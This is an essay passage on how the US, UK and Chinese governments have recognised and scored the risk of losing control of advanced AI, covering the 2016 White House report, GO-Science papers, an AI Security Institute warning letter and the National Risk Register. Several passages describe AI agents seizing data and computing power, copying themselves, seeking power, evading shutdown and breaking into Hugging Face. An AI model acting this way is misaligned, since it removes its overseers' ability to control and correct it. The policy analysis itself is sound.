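Officials asked researchers at the workshops how the government could recognise that General AI was approaching. Some expected single systems to take on broader and less structured tasks, for example a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for one method that could do what had previously taken several. A third group pointed to specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to others. For instance, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might learn Chinese to French, or Russian poetry, much more quickly.

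Developers have passed the transfer milestone. A single language model can now translate between dozens of languages and write verse in them, without separate training for each. Developers have also largely passed the unification milestone, as one neural network design, the transformer, now underlies leading systems for text, images and computer code. In 2016 the committee thought generalising any one solution had been infeasible because each application needed specific methods.

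Progress on broad tasks has come in an order the researchers did not expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to his *AI #196*. The robot that cleans a house as well as a person does not seem to have arrived, so an official waiting for it would still have been waiting when both results came out.

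The list also missed some developments, such as the cryptographic advances that the National Security Agency and two other federal cyber offices addressed in a joint statement in early December 2026. The government joined large technology companies in urging a rapid move to new encryption. Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #197* that AI will gain capabilities that people had not considered in advance. A list like this gives no early warning of such capabilities.

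President Obama was relaxed about the prospect. He told *Wired* in 2016 that there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks for general intelligence, but that if it took three decades, or five, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and figure it out. Two of the three kinds of milestone were reached within about ten years, so the task went mostly to people who were already in office or soon would be.

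The deeper fault is that the committee tied no milestone to a decision. It foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive, and it recommended that companies tell the government when a milestone was near and that its subcommittee monitor the milestones, update the list and report to senior leaders. Passing every milestone would have led only to a report to those leaders.

### How people replied in 2016

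MIRI called the White House document "very promising", though it might have been expected to object. It liked the committee's call for research on longer-term capabilities, and officials had cited a MIRI paper on failed AI predictions. MIRI was used to having its concerns dismissed, so it was progress for a White House document to describe human extinction and propose research.

The committee had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, disagreed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) compared AI's impact to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that officials knew the change would be that large and did not want to alarm the public. The committee asked for transparency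 in certain government uses of AI, but because Hibbard expected a larger change, he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced system.

Many submissions played down the risk of superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The US Chamber of Commerce mistakenly held that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient, but a program can pursue a badly chosen goal without feeling anything. Computer scientists raised better objections. The scientific society that had raised high-speed trading said most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and Sven Koenig, for another professional group, said it was decades away and might never come. Given this advice, the committee's position was moderate. Engadget's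 *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* fairly summarised it as the view that General AI was decades off and broad regulation was unnecessary for now.

### The modern version: AI as normal technology

It is now hard to defend the White House's conclusion by arguing that capable AI is remote. The best modern case for something similar does not rely on that argument. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Five months later, they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity as a normal technology, and they expect AI to transform society over decades.

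Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around it. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, they expect slow change even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

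They next focus on a system's power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings, rather than its intelligence. People can keep power from a very capable system by limiting its access, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent because AI should be compared with a person working with AI. Finally, they call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system acts against its makers' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter, as further observations settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth.

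From this they conclude that governments should invest in resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. They list "no regret" measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These measures resemble the 2016 position, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject the White House's central claim that governments need not choose which future to prepare for. They write that defences against one future can make the other worse. Releasing powerful models openly spreads the means of defence and prevents monopoly, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Licensing a handful of developers would have the opposite effects. Where the two conflict, they advise governments to favour openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

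The fullest reply came from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. Their best argument is that even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, AI companies can adopt it quickly, because they are skilled, lightly regulated and already use their own newest models for research. The decades that factories took to adopt earlier technology therefore don't show how fast AI companies can change.

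The AI Futures Project also objects to the category of speculative risk. Skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, so nuclear risk is not much better established than AI risk. In early March 2020, some people declined to worry about COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The project argues that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety. This seems right, and it also applies to the White House, which had called the long-term risks speculative. Still, the two camps agree on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project considered them "75% allies".

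In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI would change the economy slowly, but not the reassurance about its dangers. He argued that AI's unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They called a measure extraordinary if it restricts activity before any harm occurs, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, but they argued that AI has no such bottleneck and that openly released models trail the best ones by only a few months.

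The objection about burdening the wrong people applies to misuse, where a criminal abuses a company's tool, but not to loss of control, where the company's own system does the harm and the company is responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan also conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisational adoption. An AI system that had escaped human control would not have to wait either, so slow adoption offers little protection against the danger the White House described in 2016.

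Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Kapoor and Narayanan were gloomier in the May essay, where they called government efforts on resilience underwhelming and could not point to any concrete federal action, even on measures that both camps want. The 2016 committee had relied on ordinary policy work to build capacity for the extreme case, and by this account much of that work has not happened.

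Some people support the policy but reject the premise. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about policy precisely because AI is abnormal, since a country that slows its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks is in trouble. *Radical Optionality* argues for building government capacity now because there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what it will be like.

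Narayanan added a condition to his view in his July 2026 conference talk, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He did not expect recursive self-improvement to change everything at once. He said the term might mean only that a model tests many small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, and that curing diseases would still require clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years. He also said that AI remained far better at tasks whose results people can check than at creative ones, with nothing close to the great "Eureka moments" of science.

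That autumn's mathematical results have made the last point hard to maintain, although a supporter could reply that a proof is the kind of result a computer can check. The point about clinical trials is sound, but it concerns how soon AI will bring benefits, and trials would not delay a system that could break into computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to track. It would be a good measure of how quickly AI is changing offices and hospitals, but a government watching it could easily miss a company that had automated its own research.

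## When a government counts as having recognised the risk

Official bodies can acknowledge a risk to very different degrees. In 2016 the White House discussed the intelligence explosion and concluded that it should hardly affect policy, while Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote twenty pages about AI without mentioning the idea. Critics often say that governments have known about the danger all along, but whether that is true of these two depends on what counts as knowing.

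The lowest degree of recognition is silence, when officials write about AI without mentioning the risk. At the second, they mention the risk only to dismiss it. At the third, they refuse to rule it out, holding that the evidence does not settle the matter. At the fourth, they affirm that the risk is real, however unlikely, and that the government ought to act on it. At the highest, the government also makes a named person or office responsible for the risk and gives them a budget to deal with it.

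A speaker who refuses to rule something out has not affirmed it, although the two statements can sound much alike. Suppose a surveyor inspects a house you want to buy. If he writes that he could not get into the loft and so cannot rule out rot, he has mainly protected himself. If he writes that he saw signs of rot and that you should open up the roof before you sign, he has made a claim that could be wrong and given you a reason to spend money.

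The degrees measure commitment and have little to do with probability, so a government can affirm a danger that it puts at one in a hundred. Each degree also applies to only one risk at a time. One day in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. At Prime Minister's Questions the same day, Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it might also help keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. That answer recognises a risk from AI but counts as silence on loss of control.

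### Britain's position from 2018 to 2021

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018. The peers thought that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They mentioned superintelligent machines only to dismiss them, writing that the real opportunities and risks were more mundane, though still pressing. Their chapter on mitigating risks dealt with legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. One of the five principles they proposed for an ethical code was that people should never give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. It is a good principle, but it assumes that people can withhold that power, and they could not if a system had escaped their control.

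The government replied in June 2018. Ministers customarily answer a select committee's recommendations, which in this case concerned matters such as skills, data, investment and regulation, so they had no occasion to say what they thought about superintelligence. Their silence is weak evidence about their opinions, but it shows how a dismissal in Parliament can leave a government with no need to take a position.

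Three years later, in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, ministers wrote that they took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI with goals other than its makers', and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. They had thus affirmed the risk more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They also asked the Office for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term AI safety. This was a first step towards making someone responsible for the risk, but the Office's coordinating role did not make it answerable for the result, and the words "long term" left every department free to work on something else first.

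### What GO-Science found in 2023

GO-Science's next statement, *Future risks of frontier AI*, was more cautious and much longer than the one in the 2021 strategy. It came out on 25 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The words "Not a statement of government policy" appear beneath its title. Officials worked on it from April to September, drawing on more than 50 experts.

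GO-Science asked experts when AGI might arrive. Their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some did not think it possible at all. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Earlier surveys gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. GO-Science gave several reasons for the disagreement: experts defined AGI differently, many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, and independent researchers usually could not examine the newest models.

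The experts also disagreed about how AGI might come about. Some thought existing designs would deliver the necessary breakthroughs if given more computing power, data and money. Others thought this approach would reach a limit, after which progress would need new designs and better hardware. GO-Science said the existing approach could falter because of a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from larger models, a lack of good training data, or slow adoption.

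GO-Science then set AGI aside, for a better reason than the White House had given in 2016, and one that does not depend on how far away AGI is. It argued that a model's danger depends on what the model can do and how people use it. A system might far surpass people at some tasks and lag behind them at others, so that nobody would call it AGI, and still be very dangerous.

GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI "could pose an existential threat" if it is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely. The first statement alone commits the government to very little, because nobody can have enough evidence to rule out harm from a system that does not exist yet. GO-Science also said that a catastrophe would require a system to outpace the measures meant to contain it, gain control over critical systems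 and avoid being switched off. This is more useful because officials can watch for each of these conditions.

"Highly unlikely" is harder to interpret. British intelligence analysts use the phrase for probabilities of roughly 10 to 20%, which would be alarming for human extinction. GO-Science was reporting the opinion of "many experts" and gave no number, so the phrase probably meant something lower and vaguer. A minister could not have told from it whether the probability was closer to one in ten or one in ten million.

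The AI agents GO-Science described would now seem primitive. AutoGPT, an early program that tried to pursue a goal by itself, often got stuck in a loop. GO-Science said that to become more generally capable, future systems would need, among other things, better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, and some ability to improve themselves after release. It suggested that a first step towards self-improvement might be AI producing training data or giving feedback to other models during training.

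### Five futures for 2030

The same paper outlined five scenarios for 2030, and GO-Science published the full version as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (January 2024). GO-Science consulted over 70 experts for the two publications. It scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on five uncertainties: how capable, accessible and safe AI systems are, how much people use them and how well countries cooperate.

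| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs with narrow systems and face a public backlash | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some built for crime, overwhelm the authorities | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
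| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | People rely on a system that may be too general for anyone to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science did not intend these scenarios as predictions. It left out new government measures so that officials could test their own policies against each future, and it left out good futures because most of the experts thought they would require government action. Countries cooperate best in the scenario where AI disappoints. That may be an accident of the design, but it is consistent with states finding it easier to agree about things they have little interest in.

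None of the summaries ends in a permanent loss of human control. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" comes closest. It describes agents that take over data and computing power to finish their tasks, regardless of side effects. Those agents come from open-source developers in the late 2020s, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in the field.

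GO-Science also recommended low-regret measures, which are worthwhile even if the feared risk never materialises. It wanted governments to address bias in AI models, improve people's skills in using AI safely, and strengthen international collaboration. Collaboration would help against a system that nobody could switch off, but the other two would do little. Officials went much further than Walport's report by imagining AI that escaped its overseers' control, but they mostly recommended measures that he could have proposed in 2016.

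The two GO-Science papers do not rule out the danger, which is a lower degree of recognition than the 2021 strategy reached. In that strategy, ministers made a commitment in a single sentence, with little evidence behind it. GO-Science had gathered a good deal of evidence but, because of its role, made no commitment.

### An owner for the research, but not for the response

On 26 October 2023, the day after GO-Science published, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech at the Royal Society that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes called superintelligence. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* records that he then said people did not need to lose sleep over this, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he also said the consequences would be "incredibly serious",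 and he pointed to £100 million already invested in a government taskforce on AI safety. He announced a public institute to test models, now known as AISI. He said he would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

Britain had a funded AI Safety Institute (AISI) while its prime minister was telling people not to lose sleep over the risk. He had acknowledged a remote risk and paid scientists to study it, which was reasonable. But AISI was responsible only for the research, and no minister was responsible for deciding what to do if it found serious danger.

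The Labour government that followed sounded less interested. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In the same speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but still listed among its subjects how AI could undermine human control. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems", as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reported. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle acknowledged to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

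In August 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), her work included helping Britain to "prepare for the impacts of transformative AI". Because she held both jobs, a warning from the institute's researchers would have a more direct route to the prime minister.

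### The letter of 29 November 2026

Fifteen months later, the institute's two directors wrote Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). His office published it the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, their central judgement was that on the current course AI systems might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain". They were blunter about existing safety techniques, writing that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

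They based the warning mainly on how much of their own research AI companies had handed to AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised the figures. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's usual prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model fully autonomously.

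De Zoete and Burnikell thought that partial automation was dangerous too. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems miss can pass into the next generation of models. In 2016 Walport had asked who would check the software that monitors other software, a question that the companies making the software faced every day by 2026.

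The directors also warned that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, the 2016 White House plan to wait for milestones would fail when it mattered most.

The letter itself gives several reasons for caution. It was not known when progress would speed up, or by how much. Shortages of chips or training data might slow it, as might AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the companies' own estimates, and companies gain from appearing to have very productive agents. GO-Science had made a similar point about forecasts of AGI. The institute also runs its own tests. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight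 months, and by February 2026 in under five. These tests are better evidence of fast progress, though they concern hacking and are not direct evidence about control.

Burnham endorsed the letter, saying the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair. He also set out four "guardrails" that he wanted other countries to accept: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. He planned to turn these into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The recent Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered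 cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous spending review.

This is the furthest any British government has gone in recognising the risk. The prime minister has affirmed it, he chairs a committee responsible for it, and the government has announced a large sum of money. This recognition has two weaknesses. The committee is also supposed to "unlock the opportunities of AI", which may conflict with managing the risk. And the Prime Minister's Office gave a single total for three purposes, two of which are defences against hackers, so the government could spend nearly all of the money without reducing the chance that a system escapes control.

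Burnham's change of mind was also recent. When he took office in July, AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Tom Ough of UnHerd thought the prime minister deserved some credit for changing his mind, but that it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". But Burnham had already given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table by September. He probably changed his position in November because several things happened at once, including the letter and the cyberattack on the welfare ministry.

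### The United States and China

In the United States, official recognition has moved in the opposite direction. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers that could make a powerful model subject to its reporting rules. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Six weeks later Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan disliked the term AGI, but he expected systems that fit it within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He said the government had understood most of the previous century's revolutionary technologies early because the Pentagon had funded them, but officials had less insight into AI because private companies had paid for it.

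The episode's title goes further than Buchanan, who had already left office and was describing his own expectations. Expecting AGI is also different from recognising that people might lose control of it, since many people look forward to AGI.

Trump himself said in September 2026, when asked about human extinction, that he had no concerns about it. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), however, the White House said in November that he had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science and technology advisers. That report may still change the official position.

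Chinese officials have used stronger language for longer. Ethical norms that the government issued in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and its Global AI Governance Initiative repeated this in October 2023. But this wording could mean anything from keeping soldiers in charge of weapons to making sure that chatbots obey the state. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, is better evidence that Chinese officials have the same danger in mind as de Zoete and Burnikell. The committee wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. This affirms the risk more explicitly than anything GO-Science had published the year before, though it came from a technical body in a document without the force of law.

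Other leaders have committed themselves by signing joint statements. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reported.

### Does a state know what only its advisers have written?

GO-Science's 2023 disclaimer raises the question of whose view a document or statement represents, which also applies to the Chinese framework, Buchanan's interview and the 2014 chapter by Beckstead and Ord. When GO-Science's paper came out, the City AM article *No10* reported that Downing Street could not rule out an existential threat from AI. Formally that was wrong, since Downing Street had adopted no such view. The article also attributed the judgement "highly unlikely" to GO-Science's own experts, although GO-Science was reporting the opinion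 of people it had consulted.

Not everything officials write about a risk should count as government recognition of it, because a large state employs people to think about nearly every subject. Britain's Ministry of Defence collected UFO reports for decades, but that did not show that the government believed aliens were visiting. If an adviser's paper were enough, governments would count as having recognised almost every danger anyone has imagined.

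The opposite rule, that only ministers' words count, is worse because it would reward ministers for not reading their briefing papers. A government could fund research into a danger for ten years and, after the disaster, truthfully say that it had never taken a view.

The cases differ in what happened after the advisers finished writing. A state knows about a danger once someone who could act on a report about it has received that report, even if nobody in authority agrees with it. The government can then no longer plead ignorance, although it may still have good reasons to do nothing. It has recognised the danger only when a person with authority answers the report and accepts at least part of it.

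On this test, the 2014 chapter informed the state, because Walport commissioned the volume and replied to the chapter in his own report. He agreed that governments should scan the horizon for such events, but this was weak recognition. The 2023 paper was recognised more strongly. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it "a watershed moment" and said that Britain was the first country to "formally summarise" the risks, according to City AM. Sunak gave his speech on the same risks the next day. Given these statements, the paper's disclaimer meant only that the government had not chosen a policy, not that it was uninformed. The letter of November 2026 clearly meets the test, because it was addressed to the prime minister, who read its conclusion aloud to MPs.

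Buchanan's interview shows the limits of this reasoning. He had worked in the White House and his expectations were presumably known there, but a podcast recorded after he left office cannot show who received what information or how they responded.

### Does a leader's denial undo an agency's finding?

Suppose a government's volcano observatory reports magma rising under a mountain, but the president tells reporters the volcano is dormant. The mayor of the nearest town can still read the report, and can close the school if the law allows her to. But the transport ministry will not send buses for an evacuation, because no official wants to spend money on a danger the president has denied. The government still knows about the risk, but the denial has removed its commitment to act. The denial also makes the president's position worse if the volcano erupts, since he had the report.

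So Trump's lack of concern does not mean that the American state knows nothing about loss of control, and it does not stop the state from acting on dangers that worry it more. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because officials feared that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The officials had no specific legal authority to block the release. The administration clearly thought that some AI was dangerous, but it feared that criminals and foreign states would use the model. A government can worry a great deal about that without ever considering that the model itself might be dangerous.

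A government's denial of the risk does lasting damage when it affects the body that monitors the risk. The Associated Press reported in November that the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money, which is possible because it has little of either.

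Kyle also dismissed the pessimists in his Munich speech, but he left the scientists in place, with their budget, their access to the companies' models and the control of AI still among their research subjects. Twenty-one months later their successors wrote the letter that changed the prime minister's mind. When a leader plays down a risk, it is therefore worth checking whether the people who study it can still do so and publish their findings, as they could in Britain. In the United States, the best sign is whether the president's science advisers publish their report on AI's risks, and whether anyone in the White House answers it.

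## How national risk assessments score a risk without precedent

A government that accepts that people could lose control of AI still has to decide how much that risk matters compared with floods, power cuts and war. Many governments compare risks in a national risk register, a list of possible emergencies that officials score by a common method. The UK government's latest is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

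### How an entry gets its score

In the UK, each risk has a lead government department, which must score it and make sure that plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). The department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible after officials exclude very unlikely ones. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and other services for several weeks.

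Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For deliberate attacks they look only two years ahead, because those threats change faster. Next they score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combine the scores into one. Panels of outside experts challenge the results. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the likelihood and impact bands, and its *National Risk Register* (2025) gives examples of the deaths and costs for each impact band.

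| Score | Chance of the scenario | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two scores determine the risk's position on a grid, with likelihood on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical. The 2026 edition covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Seven of the risks are new, including a cyberattack on the water system and interference in British democracy. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI's effect on cyberattacks was one reason for the update.

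Cabinet Office guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) tells departments to base each scenario on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Hydrologists have long records of floods, but there is no record of machines permanently escaping human control, so a department writing that scenario would have to rely on laboratory tests, smaller incidents and argument.

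### Why AI has no score

No department has had to write one for the register, because the government classes AI as a "chronic" risk and only acute risks go on the grid. Acute risks are events with a beginning and an end that may need an emergency response, such as a fire or terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics.

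AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. In the 2025 edition, officials wrote that it had implications for both chronic and acute risks, but gave only two examples: more misinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. They moved the detail into a separate document, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and GO-Science published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks and gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that scoring likelihood works less well for systemic, enduring problems.

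The analysis has a four-page entry on AI that covers bias, privacy, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks, bioweapons and an arms race between countries. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but does not mention loss of control. It cites an annex to GO-Science's 2023 paper on the dangers of frontier AI, but only as evidence that AI systems can pass exams and make pictures.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. He did not say how likely that department thought they were. The seven risks added to the register in July did not include loss of control.

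When a risk is put on the chronic list, planners can't work out from its entry how many people they might need to help, or how soon. The entry offers possible futures and examples of policies, with a note that these may not be current government policy. The acute entry for a pandemic, by contrast, includes a scenario, a likelihood and a list of what the country would need, such as contact tracing, stockpiles and plans for excess deaths. Other officials then build on it, as in the health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which repeats the register's figures for illness and deaths.

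Departments must also show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so AI affects the risk grid indirectly. If AI makes hacking easier, for example, officials can raise the score for a cyberattack. This method covers criminals who misuse AI, but not an AI system that acts against its operators, because the register has no acute entry for that.

The chronic label is defensible because people might lose control gradually, by handing over one task after another, and a government would deal with that through laws and policy rather than emergency services. But some losses of control would be distinct events. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had a start, a victim and an end, like any other cyberattack. The register could list a larger incident of that kind as an acute risk and keep gradual loss of control as a chronic one.

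### Extinction on the grid

Suppose, for illustration, that officials did score the extreme case and thought there was a 0.1% chance that AI would kill everyone in Britain in the next five years. Britain has about 69 million people, so the expected number of deaths (the chance multiplied by the toll) would be about 69,000.

The register's pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which gives up to 840,000 deaths. In 2026 the government put the chance of a pandemic at 5–25%, so the expected number of deaths is between 42,000 and 210,000. The third row of the table below shows an imaginary accident that has the same 0.1% chance as the extinction scenario and kills 1,100 people.

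| Scenario | Chance in five years | Likelihood score | Deaths in Britain | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic in the register | 5–25% | 4 | 840,000 | 5 | 42,000–210,000 |
| AI kills everyone (illustration) | 0.1% | 1 | 69 million | 5 | 69,000 |
| Large accident (illustration) | 0.1% | 1 | 1,100 | 5 | About 1 |

The extinction scenario and the accident share a square on the grid, although the extinction scenario has more than 60,000 times as many expected deaths. The pandemic is three columns to the right and looks far more serious than the extinction scenario, although their expected deaths are similar. This happens because the top impact band starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. In 2026 the government raised the failure of the water supply to this band, so a national loss of drinking water now has the same impact score as the death of the entire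 British population would.

In the lower impact bands, the maximum number of deaths rises about fivefold from each band to the next. If officials had continued that pattern, the pandemic would score 9 for impact and the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. The likelihood scale has a similar fault at the bottom, where chances of one in 600 and one in a billion both score 1.

The pandemic figure probably overstates deaths because it assumes that nobody acts to slow the disease. The extinction figure counts only people alive in Britain, not people elsewhere or those who would have been born later. Correcting either figure would not make the grid better at distinguishing the two risks.

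The register's scoring grid is defensible as a tool for emergency planners. The register covers a range of emergencies so that planners can prepare for consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. Once a disaster is big enough to overwhelm every hospital, a higher score would not change what the hospitals should do, and nobody can plan for the aftermath of extinction. But the government also tells organisations to use the scales to compare threats and prioritise their actions, and it uses likelihood and impact to draw up its list of the country's "most significant" risks. A scale that stops at 1,000 deaths is misleading for these purposes.

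### What American law has required

American officials also distinguished events from trends. In 2011 President Obama ordered a Strategic National Risk Assessment to identify the emergencies the country most needed to prepare for, and the Department of Homeland Security published a summary that December. The assessment covered 23 kinds of event, from hurricanes and pandemics to nuclear terrorism. Officials included only events with a distinct beginning and end, which excluded social and economic trends. AI was not on the list, which is unsurprising for 2011.

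Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have since used the 2011 assessment to classify losses of control. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by how severe they would be and how hard they would be to stop. They call an incident a "deviation" if it does too little economic damage to count as a national-level event under the assessment. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can contain it, perhaps at enormous cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

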